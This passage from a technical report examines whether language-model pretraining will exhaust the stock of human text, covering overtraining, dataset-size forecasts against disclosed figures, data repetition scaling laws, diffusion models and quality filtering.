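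Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out when this pays. On top of the 6ND operations for training, a model needs about 2N operations for each token it later processes for users. If it processes T tokens in use, its lifetime cost is

6ND + 2NT

Suppose a developer plans a compute-optimal model of 13 billion parameters and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens for users. A 7-billion-parameter model can reach the same loss if it trains on more text. Training it takes about 0.7 × 10²² more operations, but using it takes 2.4 × 10²² fewer, which reduces total lifetime computation by 17%. The best model gets smaller as use increases. For 10 trillion tokens of use, the model that matches the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model with the least total computation has 13.6 billion parameters and trains on 2.84 times as much text.

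Sardana and colleagues used DeepMind's published constants, including the mistakes that Besiroglu and colleagues later found, so the exact sizes they calculated are doubtful. The shift toward smaller models still holds, because a model with fewer parameters uses less compute for every token it processes.

They also tested whether small models keep learning from so much text by training 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, without repeating any data. The smallest model was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter. However, a formula fitted only to runs with ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overestimated the benefit of extra text at extreme ratios. The analysis also assumes that a developer is short of compute and has plenty of text, so overtraining would be much less attractive if text became scarce.

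Overtraining uses up text faster, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of tokens per parameter. If r is that number, the same substitution as before gives D = √(rC/6). At fixed compute, raising r fivefold, from 20 to 100, multiplies D by √5, or 2.24, and makes the model 2.24 times smaller. At the historical growth rate, D grows by a factor of 2.24 in a little less than a year, which is why Villalobos and colleagues found that fivefold overtraining would bring the crossing date forward from 2028 to 2027. The stock would then run out at around 6 × 10²⁷ operations instead of 5 × 10²⁸. Overtraining by a factor of 100 would take ten times as much text, and Epoch AI calculated that the stock would then be gone by 2025.

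The team's figure of fivefold overtraining was a judgement. In its model of a profit-maximising developer, the best degree of overtraining ranged from almost none to about a hundredfold, depending on how strongly customers respond to price and quality. Meta's Llama 3 family covers much of that range, with less overtraining in the larger models, which are more expensive to overtrain. The team put the 8-billion-parameter model at close to 100 times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters and the 70-billion one at about 10 times. The largest, with 405 billion parameters, had 38.5 tokens per parameter according to Epoch AI, which is about twice the optimum.

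Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training data to active parameters in downloadable models grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022, reaching 20 times the Chinchilla ratio by August 2025. Part of this rise must come from the switch to mixture-of-experts designs. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, had 400 training tokens per active parameter but only 22 per total parameter, which is barely above the Chinchilla ratio.

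### The forecasts against the record

The 2022 version of the forecast predicted that developers would have used all high-quality text by 2024. It put the stock of such text at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that good training data was roughly half web pages and half curated material such as books and scientific papers. Demand grew about as expected. In April 2024, Meta released a Llama 3 model trained on 15 trillion tokens. But the supply estimate was too low. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could work better than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold, and that models could benefit from training on the same text more than once, which raised it by another factor of two to five. The estimate rose mainly because researchers considered a larger share of web pages worth using, not because the web had more pages, and their judgment could change again.

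The 2024 version can now be compared with two years of disclosed dataset sizes. Epoch AI keeps a list of them, and *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, collects others. Developers also publish their own figures, as in *Kimi K2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026). Microsoft AI (2026) did so for MAI-Thinking-1, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the figure for Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot built by training Kimi K2 further.

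| Model | Released | Training tokens (trillions) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 15 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 | *Buy versus Build an LLM* |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 30, including images | Epoch AI |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 | *Buy versus Build an LLM* |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 | *Kimi K2* |
| GLM-4.5 | August 2025 | 23 | *Buy versus Build an LLM* |
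| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 15 more, not all text | SiliconANGLE |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | 30 | Microsoft AI |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 | *Motif 3* |

If training datasets grew 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, they would reach 24 trillion in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3 was well above that trend, at 36 trillion tokens. No 2026 model with a disclosed token count has used more, so all of them are well below the trend.

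The figures are not strictly comparable. The Motif team estimates that its 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with other tokenizers. Some totals may also include repeated or machine-written text. More importantly, the table has no flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Villalobos and colleagues also lacked token counts for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and had to infer from estimated compute that each had probably used around 13 trillion.

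Epoch AI's newer figures point to faster growth. The trend given with its list of dataset sizes is 3.7-fold a year, which would have taken the largest dataset to 137 trillion tokens by 2026. The list puts gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in August 2025, near that level at 150 trillion. OpenAI has not published a token count, and the figure appears to come from dividing the model's estimated compute, 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, by six times its 5 billion active parameters, which gives about 160 trillion. If it is right, OpenAI trained a fairly small model on a number of tokens equal to half the effective stock, but nobody outside the company knows how much of the data was human text or how many times it was repeated. The list also mixes units. It gives 2 trillion for one Llama 2 model and 1.5 trillion for another, although Meta trained both on the same number of tokens, because the lower figure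 is in words.

Growth in training compute provides another check on the forecast. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A compute-optimal model with that budget would need about 41 trillion tokens. The forecast exhausts the stock at a budget a hundred times larger. If compute keeps growing at that rate, it will reach that budget 2.9 years after Grok 4's July 2025 release, in the middle of 2028, which matches the original median.

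Compute is growing on schedule, but the disclosed datasets have stopped growing. Developers may be struggling to find more text worth using, or they may be getting more from using their compute for other things, such as reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens and V4 Flash on 32 trillion, although Pro has nearly four times as many active parameters. Its whole corpus is "more than 32T tokens", so it seems to have trained each model on roughly everything it had collected, once. This would fit a shortage of good text, but it would also fit the company simply finding it convenient to build one corpus for both models.

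Microsoft's figure is the most useful for checking estimates of the supply, because the company used only human-written text in pretraining and tried to remove AI-generated pages. Its 30 trillion tokens are nearly a third of the estimated 100 trillion different usable tokens on the indexed web. A total that large makes the most pessimistic estimates unlikely. If the indexed web held only 130 trillion tokens, the bottom of its interval, and only 10% were usable, there would be 13 trillion to train on. The comparison is loose, since Microsoft's total includes books, code and licensed material, and may include some repetition.

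Data Stewards, a site on data policy, notes that the *AI Index Report 2026* still cites the forecast that training will exhaust the stock of human text between 2026 and 2032. The most aggressive scenario, in which hundredfold overtraining exhausts the stock by 2025, has not come true for any model whose developer has disclosed its training data, and the central forecast is still unresolved.

### Is the web still growing?

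New writing could postpone the shortage, but the web seems to grow slowly. Between 2013 and 2021, the average page in Common Crawl grew from about 6,100 to 8,200 bytes of text, or 2% to 4% a year. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the number of pages in Google's index has stayed about the same for a decade, even though people keep publishing new ones. Old pages may be disappearing as fast as new ones appear, since between 2% and 16% of links break each year. Google may also be keeping its index at a fixed size by dropping the pages it values least, or the index may miss growth outside the West, where most new internet users live. The team settled on a growth rate between 0% and 10% a year.

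Common Crawl's archive grows at about the top of that range. By 2024 it had made some 250 billion copies of pages from 75 billion distinct addresses, so about 30% of its copies were of new addresses. At that rate, twelve editions the size of October 2026's, which had 2.16 billion pages, would add roughly 8 billion new addresses a year, or about 10% of the 2024 total. But an archive keeps pages that have disappeared from the web, so it grows faster than the web does.

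Some new web pages are machine-generated. OpenAI's models alone reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Little of that ends up on public pages, but those pages contain enough machine-generated text that DeepSeek and Microsoft both filter it out.

If the web held 100 trillion usable tokens and grew 5% a year, it would gain about 5 trillion usable tokens annually, less than a sixth of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on. Growing at 20% a year instead of 10% for a decade would make the supply about 2.4 times as large, which is roughly how much demand grows in one year.

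### Private messages, paid writing and books

Larger reserves exist outside the public web. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion), and that messaging apps hold about as many. The estimate for messages may be too low, because the team counted an average message of 5.66 words as 4.5 tokens, although it would be about 7 at the team's own rate of 0.8 words per token. Still, adding both reserves to the indexed web would delay the crossing by only about a year and a half, and the team doubted that developers would get to use them.

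Developers could also pay people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, a little under 90 trillion tokens. Their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars. That expense makes sense for specialised material that a model badly needs, but not for general text.

Books are the other large store of human text. Google counted about 130 million different titles in 2010, and by 2019 its library scanning project had digitised more than 40 million. A sample of 301 books that Villalobos and colleagues used to compare tokenizers averaged 587,000 characters, or about 140,000 tokens, per book. Older library volumes seem to run longer. In 2025, Harvard's library released 983,000 public domain volumes from its part of the Google project, containing 242 billion tokens, or about 250,000 per volume. At these lengths,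 all 130 million books would contain 18 to 32 trillion tokens, and the 40 million that Google had scanned would contain 6 to 10 trillion.

All the books ever published would thus supply about one training run of the size common in 2026. Adding them to 100 trillion usable tokens from the web would delay the crossing by two to four months. They may be worth more than that if a model learns more from a page of a book than from a page of the web. But most are still in copyright, and the Harvard collection, which is out of copyright, holds less than 1% as many tokens as DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on.

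## How much does training gain from reading the same text again?

A developer that has run out of new text can train on the old text again. An extra pass takes as much compute as training on the same number of new tokens, so it is worthwhile only if the model can still learn something from the text. Before 2023, most developers of large models trained on their text about once, and some researchers advised against repeating any of it.

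### The four-epoch rule

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens of web text. In one set of experiments, they fixed the model size and the compute and varied how much of the text was new. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one pass over 178 billion. Gains continued up to about 16 passes and then faded quickly. In runs with 44 passes, the loss began to rise partway through training.

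The team summarised these results in a formula for effective data, the number of fresh tokens that would give the same loss:

effective data = U(1 + R\*(1 − e^(−R/R\*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra epochs after the first, and R\* is a constant that the team estimated at about 15. When R is small, the expression is close to U(1 + R), so a repeated token counts almost as much as a new one. As R grows, the exponential term approaches zero and the effective data approaches U(1 + R\*), or about 16 times the unique text.

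If a developer trains on 10 trillion unique tokens four times, R, the number of repeats after the first pass, is 3, and the multiplier is 1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−3/15)), or about 3.72. The 40 trillion tokens of training are therefore equivalent to about 37 trillion fresh ones. Sixteen epochs are equivalent to about 105 trillion fresh tokens, and no number of epochs can exceed the equivalent of about 160 trillion.

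The supply estimate by Villalobos and colleagues relies on these results. By this formula, tripling the value of a dataset takes only about three epochs, and multiplying it by five, the team's upper limit, takes fewer than six. Multiplying it by 15 would take about 42. Even the gain from a few epochs is useful, because the optimal number of tokens grows with the square root of compute. Training for four epochs instead of one lets a developer use 16 times as much compute at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, which covers about 1.7 years of growth if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year.

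### When repetition does harm

Under the 2023 formula, extra epochs can become useless but never harmful. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged that this was wrong for extreme cases. To model the harm, Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models, with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens for up to 16 epochs. For each run, they took the actual loss and subtracted the loss that the Chinchilla formula predicts if every token is new. This difference, which measures the harm from repetition, grew with the number of epochs and the size of the model, and shrank with more unique text.

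Their simplest formula adds this cost to the original law as a penalty for overfitting:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

The data term counts repeated tokens at full value, so it keeps falling, but by less with each epoch. Each extra epoch also adds P·N/U to the loss, where P is a constant that measures how badly a given training method overfits. This penalty grows by the same amount each time, so it eventually outweighs the fall in the data term and the loss starts to rise. Doubling the model size doubles the penalty and makes the loss start rising sooner. In a more accurate version, which uses four constants for the penalty instead of one, each extra epoch does more harm than the last. Even the simplest version fits the 2023 team's own runs better than the 2023 formula does.

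The two teams gave opposite advice to a developer with a fixed amount of text and growing compute. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended spending most of the extra compute on more epochs and keeping the model fairly small. With 25 billion unique tokens, their recommended model beat the one that the Chinchilla law suggested, although it had 27% fewer parameters. Lovelace and colleagues recommended a larger model and fewer epochs once compute passes a certain level. They traced the disagreement to the constants A, B, E, α and β, which Muennighoff's team had taken from DeepMind's runs instead of fitting to its own. With those constants, its 2023 formula explained only 71% of the variation among the team's single-epoch runs, which involved no repetition. Refitting the constants raised the figure to 99%, and the formula then also favoured larger models.

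Lovelace and colleagues tested the formulas by training the model that each one recommended. They report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, and the table lists the equivalent loss.

| Unique tokens | Compute (operations) | Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | Chinchilla, counting repeats as new | 280 million | 12 | 3.23 |
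| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | Muennighoff and colleagues | 500 million | 7 | 3.17 |
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | Lovelace and colleagues | 700 million | 5 | 3.13 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | Chinchilla, counting repeats as new | 390 million | 8 | 2.94 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | Muennighoff and colleagues | 550 million | 6 | 2.93 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | Lovelace and colleagues | 700 million | 5 | 2.92 |
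| 500 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | Chinchilla, counting repeats as new | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

In the last six rows, a developer following either older formula would have doubled its compute and got a worse model. With the newer formula, the extra compute still lowered the loss. However, the newer formula leads to a model with 2.2 billion parameters, which costs about three times as much to run as one with 700 million. This is a drawback for developers who overtrain small models to keep running costs low. The runs with the lowest loss used between three and five epochs, so the four-epoch rule still holds fairly well after the correction.

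### Do larger models tolerate less repetition?

Chai and Xiong measured the value of a repeated token more directly. For each model size, they trained models on fresh text only, then found how many fresh tokens would have given the same loss as a run with repeated text. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The penalty for repetition depended on R·N/U, the same quantity as in the simplest formula by Lovelace and colleagues.

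This quantity helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about large models. When Chai and Xiong trained every model on the same billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When they increased the unique text in proportion to model size, the best number stayed near 4 at every size. A larger model therefore needs fewer epochs only if the amount of unique text does not grow with it.

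They also calculated how many epochs it takes for the average repeated token to be worth half as much as a fresh one. The number is about 2.7(D/N)^0.24, where D counts all training tokens, including repeats. That is four or five epochs at Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300, so overtrained models should tolerate more repetition. At 210 tokens per parameter, the median for recent conventional models with 10 to 100 billion parameters, the formula gives nearly ten epochs.

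The order of the repeats also matters. Training on each portion of the text several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with returning to it once per epoch, while shuffling the portions within an epoch barely changed the loss. Repeating a small part of the text many times also gave a slightly higher loss than repeating a larger part fewer times.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) reached much more pessimistic conclusions in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and let R\* vary, whereas the 2023 formula held it constant. R\* fell as models grew and as the amount of unique text per parameter rose. At 20 tokens per parameter, their constants give an R\* of about 4 for a model with 600 million parameters and about 0.6 for one with 70 billion, the size of Chinchilla. If that is right,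 endless repetition would make a dataset worth at most 1.6 times its length for the larger model, compared with 16 times under the 2023 formula. Qin and colleagues conclude that the four-epoch rule holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters trained near Chinchilla's ratio.

This forecast is open to doubt because it applies the fitted formula to models more than a hundred times larger than any the team trained. The formula also assumes that a repeated run can never end up worse than a single pass over the same text, but Chai and Xiong found that about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check did end up worse. When they inferred the value of repeats from a fitted formula, as Qin and colleagues had done, small errors in the fit hid the trend. Their direct measurements are better evidence on overtraining, but their main grid of models stopped at 361 million parameters, so they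 do not settle what happens at 70 billion either.

### Spending compute to save text

All these results depend on the training method, and the usual methods suit developers who have plenty of text. Weight decay, a standard tool against overfitting, shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter stays large only if the training text keeps pushing it away from zero, so patterns that recur across many documents survive better than details found in only one. The usual strength of weight decay is 0.1.

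Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay to 1.0 cut the overfitting constant P by about 70%. Strong weight decay made models worse when they trained on each token once, but helped when they repeated the data many times. With 250 million unique tokens and 10¹⁹ operations, it lowered the loss from 3.14 to 3.01. Under the standard setting, the last doubling of compute had brought no improvement.

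Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get from a fixed amount of text if compute were unlimited. They started with only 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the best number of epochs for each. When they raised weight decay to as much as 3.2, about 30 times the usual strength, every increase in model size lowered the loss. They extrapolated this trend to an infinitely large model and estimated a loss of 3.43, while the usual method could get no lower than 3.75.

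They also tried ensembling, which means training several models on the same text, each with a different random starting point and document order, and averaging their predictions. Each model picks up different patterns, so the average is better than any one of them. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each outperformed the projected limit for a single model of any size. The projected loss for an unlimited number of models of unlimited size was 3.17. The usual method, which also repeats its data, would need 5.17 times as much text to match that. The best ensemble they actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched what the usual method would achieve with 3.75 times as much text.

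An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run because every member has to process every token. Distillation avoids most of this compute. The team had an ensemble of eight models write new text, then trained a single small model on a mixture of that text and the original. The student was an eighth of the ensemble's size and kept 83% of its advantage. Even when the teacher was a single model, a student of the same size outperformed it.

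Kim and colleagues also tested their methods by training an existing 3-billion-parameter model further on mathematical text. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, while one copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. The team describes this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but that figure overstates the effect of repetition and ensembling. Smaller batches alone had raised the score with 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the model trained on 73 billion tokens did not use them.

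A fivefold gain in the value of text would help a great deal, but if datasets grew 2.4-fold a year, as they did up to 2024, demand would catch up in less than two years. The method also requires much more compute. Training a single model with 1.4 billion parameters for eight epochs on 200 million tokens takes about 1,100 times as much compute as training a compute-optimal model once on the same tokens. In the same proportions, training a single model on the 30 trillion tokens that Microsoft used for MAI-Thinking-1 would take about 3 × 10²⁹ operations, or 600 times as many as the largest known training run. Milder versions of the method would require less compute but produce smaller gains.

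Unlimited compute would still leave the amount of text as a limit. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained strongly regularised models (that is, models trained with strong protection against overfitting) on 100 million to 400 million unique tokens. Like Videau and colleagues, they found that text is worth more to a larger model, which the Chinchilla formula does not allow for. They proposed a formula that combines the two shortages:

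L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The constant ρ determines how sharply a model passes from being limited by its size to being limited by its text. Fitted to the experiments of Kim and colleagues, the formula had about a fifth of the Chinchilla formula's average error. As the model size N grows without limit, the size term disappears and only more unique text, U, can lower the loss. With the team's constants, doubling the unique text from 200 million to 400 million tokens would lower the loss of an infinitely large model from 3.06 to 2.83. Data would then be the binding constraint, but only at a scale where compute is almost unlimited.

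### When only one source is scarce

Developers rarely repeat everything, because usually only some kinds of text are scarce. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) studied this case at Apple in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, using more than 2,000 training runs with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. In the main experiment, they mixed 50 million to 1 billion tokens of German with an unlimited supply of English and measured the loss on German.

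The lowest loss came after as many as 15 to 20 passes over the German text, far more than under the four-epoch rule. The fresh English text kept the model learning general patterns and made it harder to memorise the German. With 50 million German tokens, the best mixtures contained 2% to 10% German, so most of each training run was new text. Larger models overfitted the German sooner but reached a lower loss before overfitting.

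Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), at Tsinghua University and ByteDance, found lower numbers in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*. They mixed web text with mathematics, code, Wikipedia or medical text and repeated the specialised part up to seven times. About five passes worked best for mathematics, and fewer worked best for the other three. When the team kept the number of training tokens per parameter constant, the best number of passes rose slightly with model size. A developer could therefore test repetition on a small model and use the result as a cautious estimate for a large one.

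It is unclear why one team found that five passes worked best and the other found up to 20. The scarce text's small share of the best German mixtures may be part of the reason, because Chai and Xiong found that the harm from repetition grows faster than the share of training that consists of repeats. But Li and colleagues found almost the same best number of passes whether the unique specialised text was equal to a fortieth or a tenth of all the training tokens. The studies also disagree about which text can be repeated more. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, text that the model could predict well benefited from more passes. Chai and Xiong, who trained on one source at a time, found that repetition worsened results faster for text with a more predictable vocabulary, especially code.

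A developer can sometimes avoid repetition by filtering its data less strictly. Sedova and colleagues compared the top 1% of a web collection, ranked by a quality filter, with larger selections from the same collection. After 30 billion tokens of training, the mixture that used the top 10% reached a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top 1%, which the model had to repeat much more often. The best choice depends on the length of the run, since the top 5% was ahead until about 5 billion tokens. A developer can also add another kind of text, such as code. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code could double the effective amount of training data, even on tests that involved only natural language.

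These results also matter for permitted text. Fifteen passes over the 155 billion openly licensed tokens of the German Commons would supply 2.3 trillion tokens of a training run, and the rest could be in English or other languages. However, the largest German dataset in Apple's constrained experiments had only 1 billion tokens, and a developer limited to openly licensed text would have less English to mix in.

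### Diffusion language models

Ordinary language models are autoregressive, which means they predict each token from the ones before it. A diffusion language model learns to fill in blanks. For each piece of training text, the software hides a random share of the tokens, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. To write something new, the model starts with only blanks and fills them in over several steps. Because the software hides different tokens each time, the model gets a new exercise from the same text in every epoch.

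Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 autoregressive and 100 diffusion models on 25 million to 100 million unique tokens, for up to 800 epochs. With 100 million tokens, the autoregressive models did best at 50 epochs and the diffusion models at 500. They estimated R\* at about 500 for diffusion models and 15 for autoregressive models. With an R\* of 500, 100 epochs on the same text would help about as much as 91 passes over fresh text.

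Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found a similar advantage in larger experiments. A diffusion model with 1 billion parameters, trained on half a billion unique tokens, matched an autoregressive model trained on three times as many. They also trained a diffusion model and an autoregressive model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 10 billion tokens of Python for about 150 epochs, and the diffusion model overtook the autoregressive one on programming tests.

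Diffusion models need this repetition because they learn slowly from a single pass. Prabhudesai and colleagues cite estimates that diffusion models take up to 16 times as much compute as autoregressive models to reach the same loss when all the text is new. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), a companion study by much the same group as Ni's, found that for a given amount of compute, the best diffusion model trains on two to five times as much text as the best autoregressive model. A developer that switched to diffusion and still trained for one epoch would therefore make its text shortage worse. The same study estimates that a model with 10 billion parameters could train on 1 trillion tokens for about 1,100 epochs before its loss rose, but nobody has tried anything close to that.

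The dispute is over whether the comparison was fair to the autoregressive models. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. On six tests, the autoregressive model averaged 46.8% and the diffusion model 48.1%. Hiding random tokens in the autoregressive model's input was enough to raise its average to 48.0%. Two other methods raised it above the diffusion model's: stronger weight decay, to 50.0%, and dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's internal values during training, to 51.3%.

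Xu and colleagues point out that both studies in favour of diffusion had used the standard weight decay of 0.1. They repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens and models of 257 million parameters. At that setting, diffusion again had the lower loss, 3.60 against 3.88 for the autoregressive model. With strong weight decay, the loss fell to 3.48 for diffusion and 3.42 for the autoregressive model. The small remaining difference means little, because the figure for diffusion is only an upper limit on its true loss. The two models were also about level at 140 million and 664 million parameters.

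Ni and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection by adding noise and dropout to their autoregressive models, which helped but did not close the gap. They also note that they took their training settings from autoregressive research, which put diffusion at a disadvantage. Xu and colleagues' comparison also disadvantaged diffusion, because they carefully tuned the autoregressive models and gave the diffusion models the resulting weight decay. Still, a difference of 0.28 in the loss disappeared once both kinds of model had strong weight decay. Most of diffusion's advantage in small experiments probably came from comparing it with autoregressive models that had too little protection against overfitting. Nobody has published an equally careful comparison for the larger Python models.

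One technique to come out of this dispute is to train an autoregressive model on two versions of each text, one complete and one with random tokens hidden. Xu and colleagues found that this lowered the loss even when weight decay was already strong, and helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. It takes two calculations for each batch instead of one. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of training tasks, such as predicting the text from right to left or predicting tokens further ahead. It reports that such tasks let autoregressive models train productively for hundreds of epochs, and that combining different kinds lowers the loss further. Developers can therefore get at least some of the benefits of diffusion while keeping the autoregressive models they already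 know how to run.

### From small experiments to frontier models

Nearly all this evidence comes from models that are tiny by current standards. Lovelace and colleagues fitted their formula to models of up to 1 billion parameters and up to 16 epochs. Kim and colleagues used at most 1.6 billion unique tokens in their main experiments, and Xu and colleagues at most 400 million. The test of four epochs against fresh text in the 8.7-billion-parameter model used 44 billion unique tokens, about 1/700 of what Microsoft used.

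Small experiments can show which quantities matter, such as the amount of unique text per parameter, but their constants may not hold for larger models. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the published formulas' estimates of the most that repetition can achieve range from 1.6 to 16 times the unique text. The experiments' settings add to the uncertainty. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, so their limits on the number of epochs may be too low for a developer that uses it well.

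Loss may also be a poor guide to when a developer should stop training. Ni and colleagues found that models could keep improving on tests of knowledge and reasoning after their loss on unseen text had started to rise. When a model becomes overconfident, its wrong predictions increase its loss sharply, but it may still choose the right answer on a test. The best number of epochs for practical use could therefore be higher than the loss formulas suggest.

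Developers already repeat some text in larger models, as the Olmo 3 team did with its best web pages. This shows that the practice is workable, but not how much better the models would have been with new pages of the same quality. A full-scale test of the four-epoch rule would be hard to arrange. Comparing four passes over 30 trillion tokens with one pass over fresh text would require 120 trillion different tokens, more than the estimated 100 trillion usable tokens on the whole indexed web.

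## Can better filtering, machine-written text or reinforcement learning replace new human text?

Besides repeating old text, a developer that runs short of new text can choose its pages more carefully, have a model write additional text, or train its model on tasks whose answers a program can check. These three methods all reduce the need for new human text, but none removes it.

### How a classifier selects pages

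After simple rules have removed the obvious rubbish, a quality classifier scores the remaining pages, and the developer keeps those above a threshold. The classifier is a small, fast program that has learned from examples to tell good pages from ordinary ones. The one used for a corpus called FineWeb-Edu scores pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and it learned from ratings by a much larger model, Llama 3 70B.

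Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared the two ends of that scale. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores, out of 100, on 12 tests. Training on pages rated 4 or 5 gave an average of 11.8, compared with 8.8 for pages rated 0 or 1. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) projects that a model trained on FineWeb, the parent collection, needs 1.5 to 1.6 times as much compute as one trained on FineWeb-Edu to reach the same test scores.

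Filtering reduces the supply of text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied the filters behind an open corpus called DCLM-Baseline to a random sample of Common Crawl. Simple rules left 13% of the tokens, and removing duplicates and low-scoring pages cut that to 2.1%. The full DCLM-Baseline has about 3.8 trillion tokens, from an archive of 240 trillion. At Chinchilla's ratio, a model with 1 trillion parameters would need about 20 trillion tokens, and four passes over DCLM-Baseline would supply only 15 trillion.

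### Better data or better models?

In an experiment published in September 2026, Patel and Han tried to measure how much of the progress since 2019 came from data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building a model (its architecture, optimiser and training settings) and one public corpus. The earliest were GPT-2 and OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to. The latest were OLMo 2 and UltraFineWeb, a selection of web pages made with a classifier. They combined recipes and corpora from different years, trained models at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations, and searched for the best model size at each budget. Losses on different corpora are not comparable, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

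At 10¹⁹ operations, replacing the 2019 corpus with the 2025 one improved scores by the same amount as using 12.0 times the compute. Replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one was equivalent to using 3.7 times the compute. These gains average a factor of 1.51 per year for corpora and 1.24 for recipes. All 49 combinations of recipe and corpus were also trained at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations. Adding a recipe effect to a separate corpus effect explained 88% of the variation in their scores, so the benefit of a better corpus depended little on the recipe.

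The two gains still overlap when measured in compute. Multiplying them gives 44-fold, but Patel and Han report that changing both at once yields a factor of 1.57 a year, which compounds to only about 15-fold over six years. That yearly factor is also well below the threefold that Anson Ho and colleagues estimated earlier, a gap Patel and Han attribute partly to the small scale of their own runs. Their main result fits a suspicion in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that better data accounts for most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress.

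These runs were too small to show the disadvantage of having fewer pages, so the experiment measured only the benefit of selecting them carefully. Training Apertus took more than 600,000 times as much compute as the largest run. At Chinchilla's ratio, a run of 10¹⁹ operations uses about 6 billion tokens, and even the oldest and smallest corpus had enough text for that without repetition. The experiment also provides little evidence about techniques such as mixture-of-experts designs, which developers adopted mainly to make much larger runs possible.

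How the corpora rank also depends on the choice of tests. The Pile did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because its patents, scientific papers and court opinions are of little use for easy questions in everyday English. The corpora could rank quite differently on tests of programming or specialised knowledge.

Taken at face value, a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency would also cut the number of tokens needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 3.5, the square root of 12. But developers would save text only if they stopped at that level, and so far they have used the spare compute to train better models. Patel and Han also point out that most of their corpora are selections from the same Common Crawl archive, so this kind of progress relies on a finite stock of text. They did not test machine-written text or text by paid experts.

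### When strict filters stop helping

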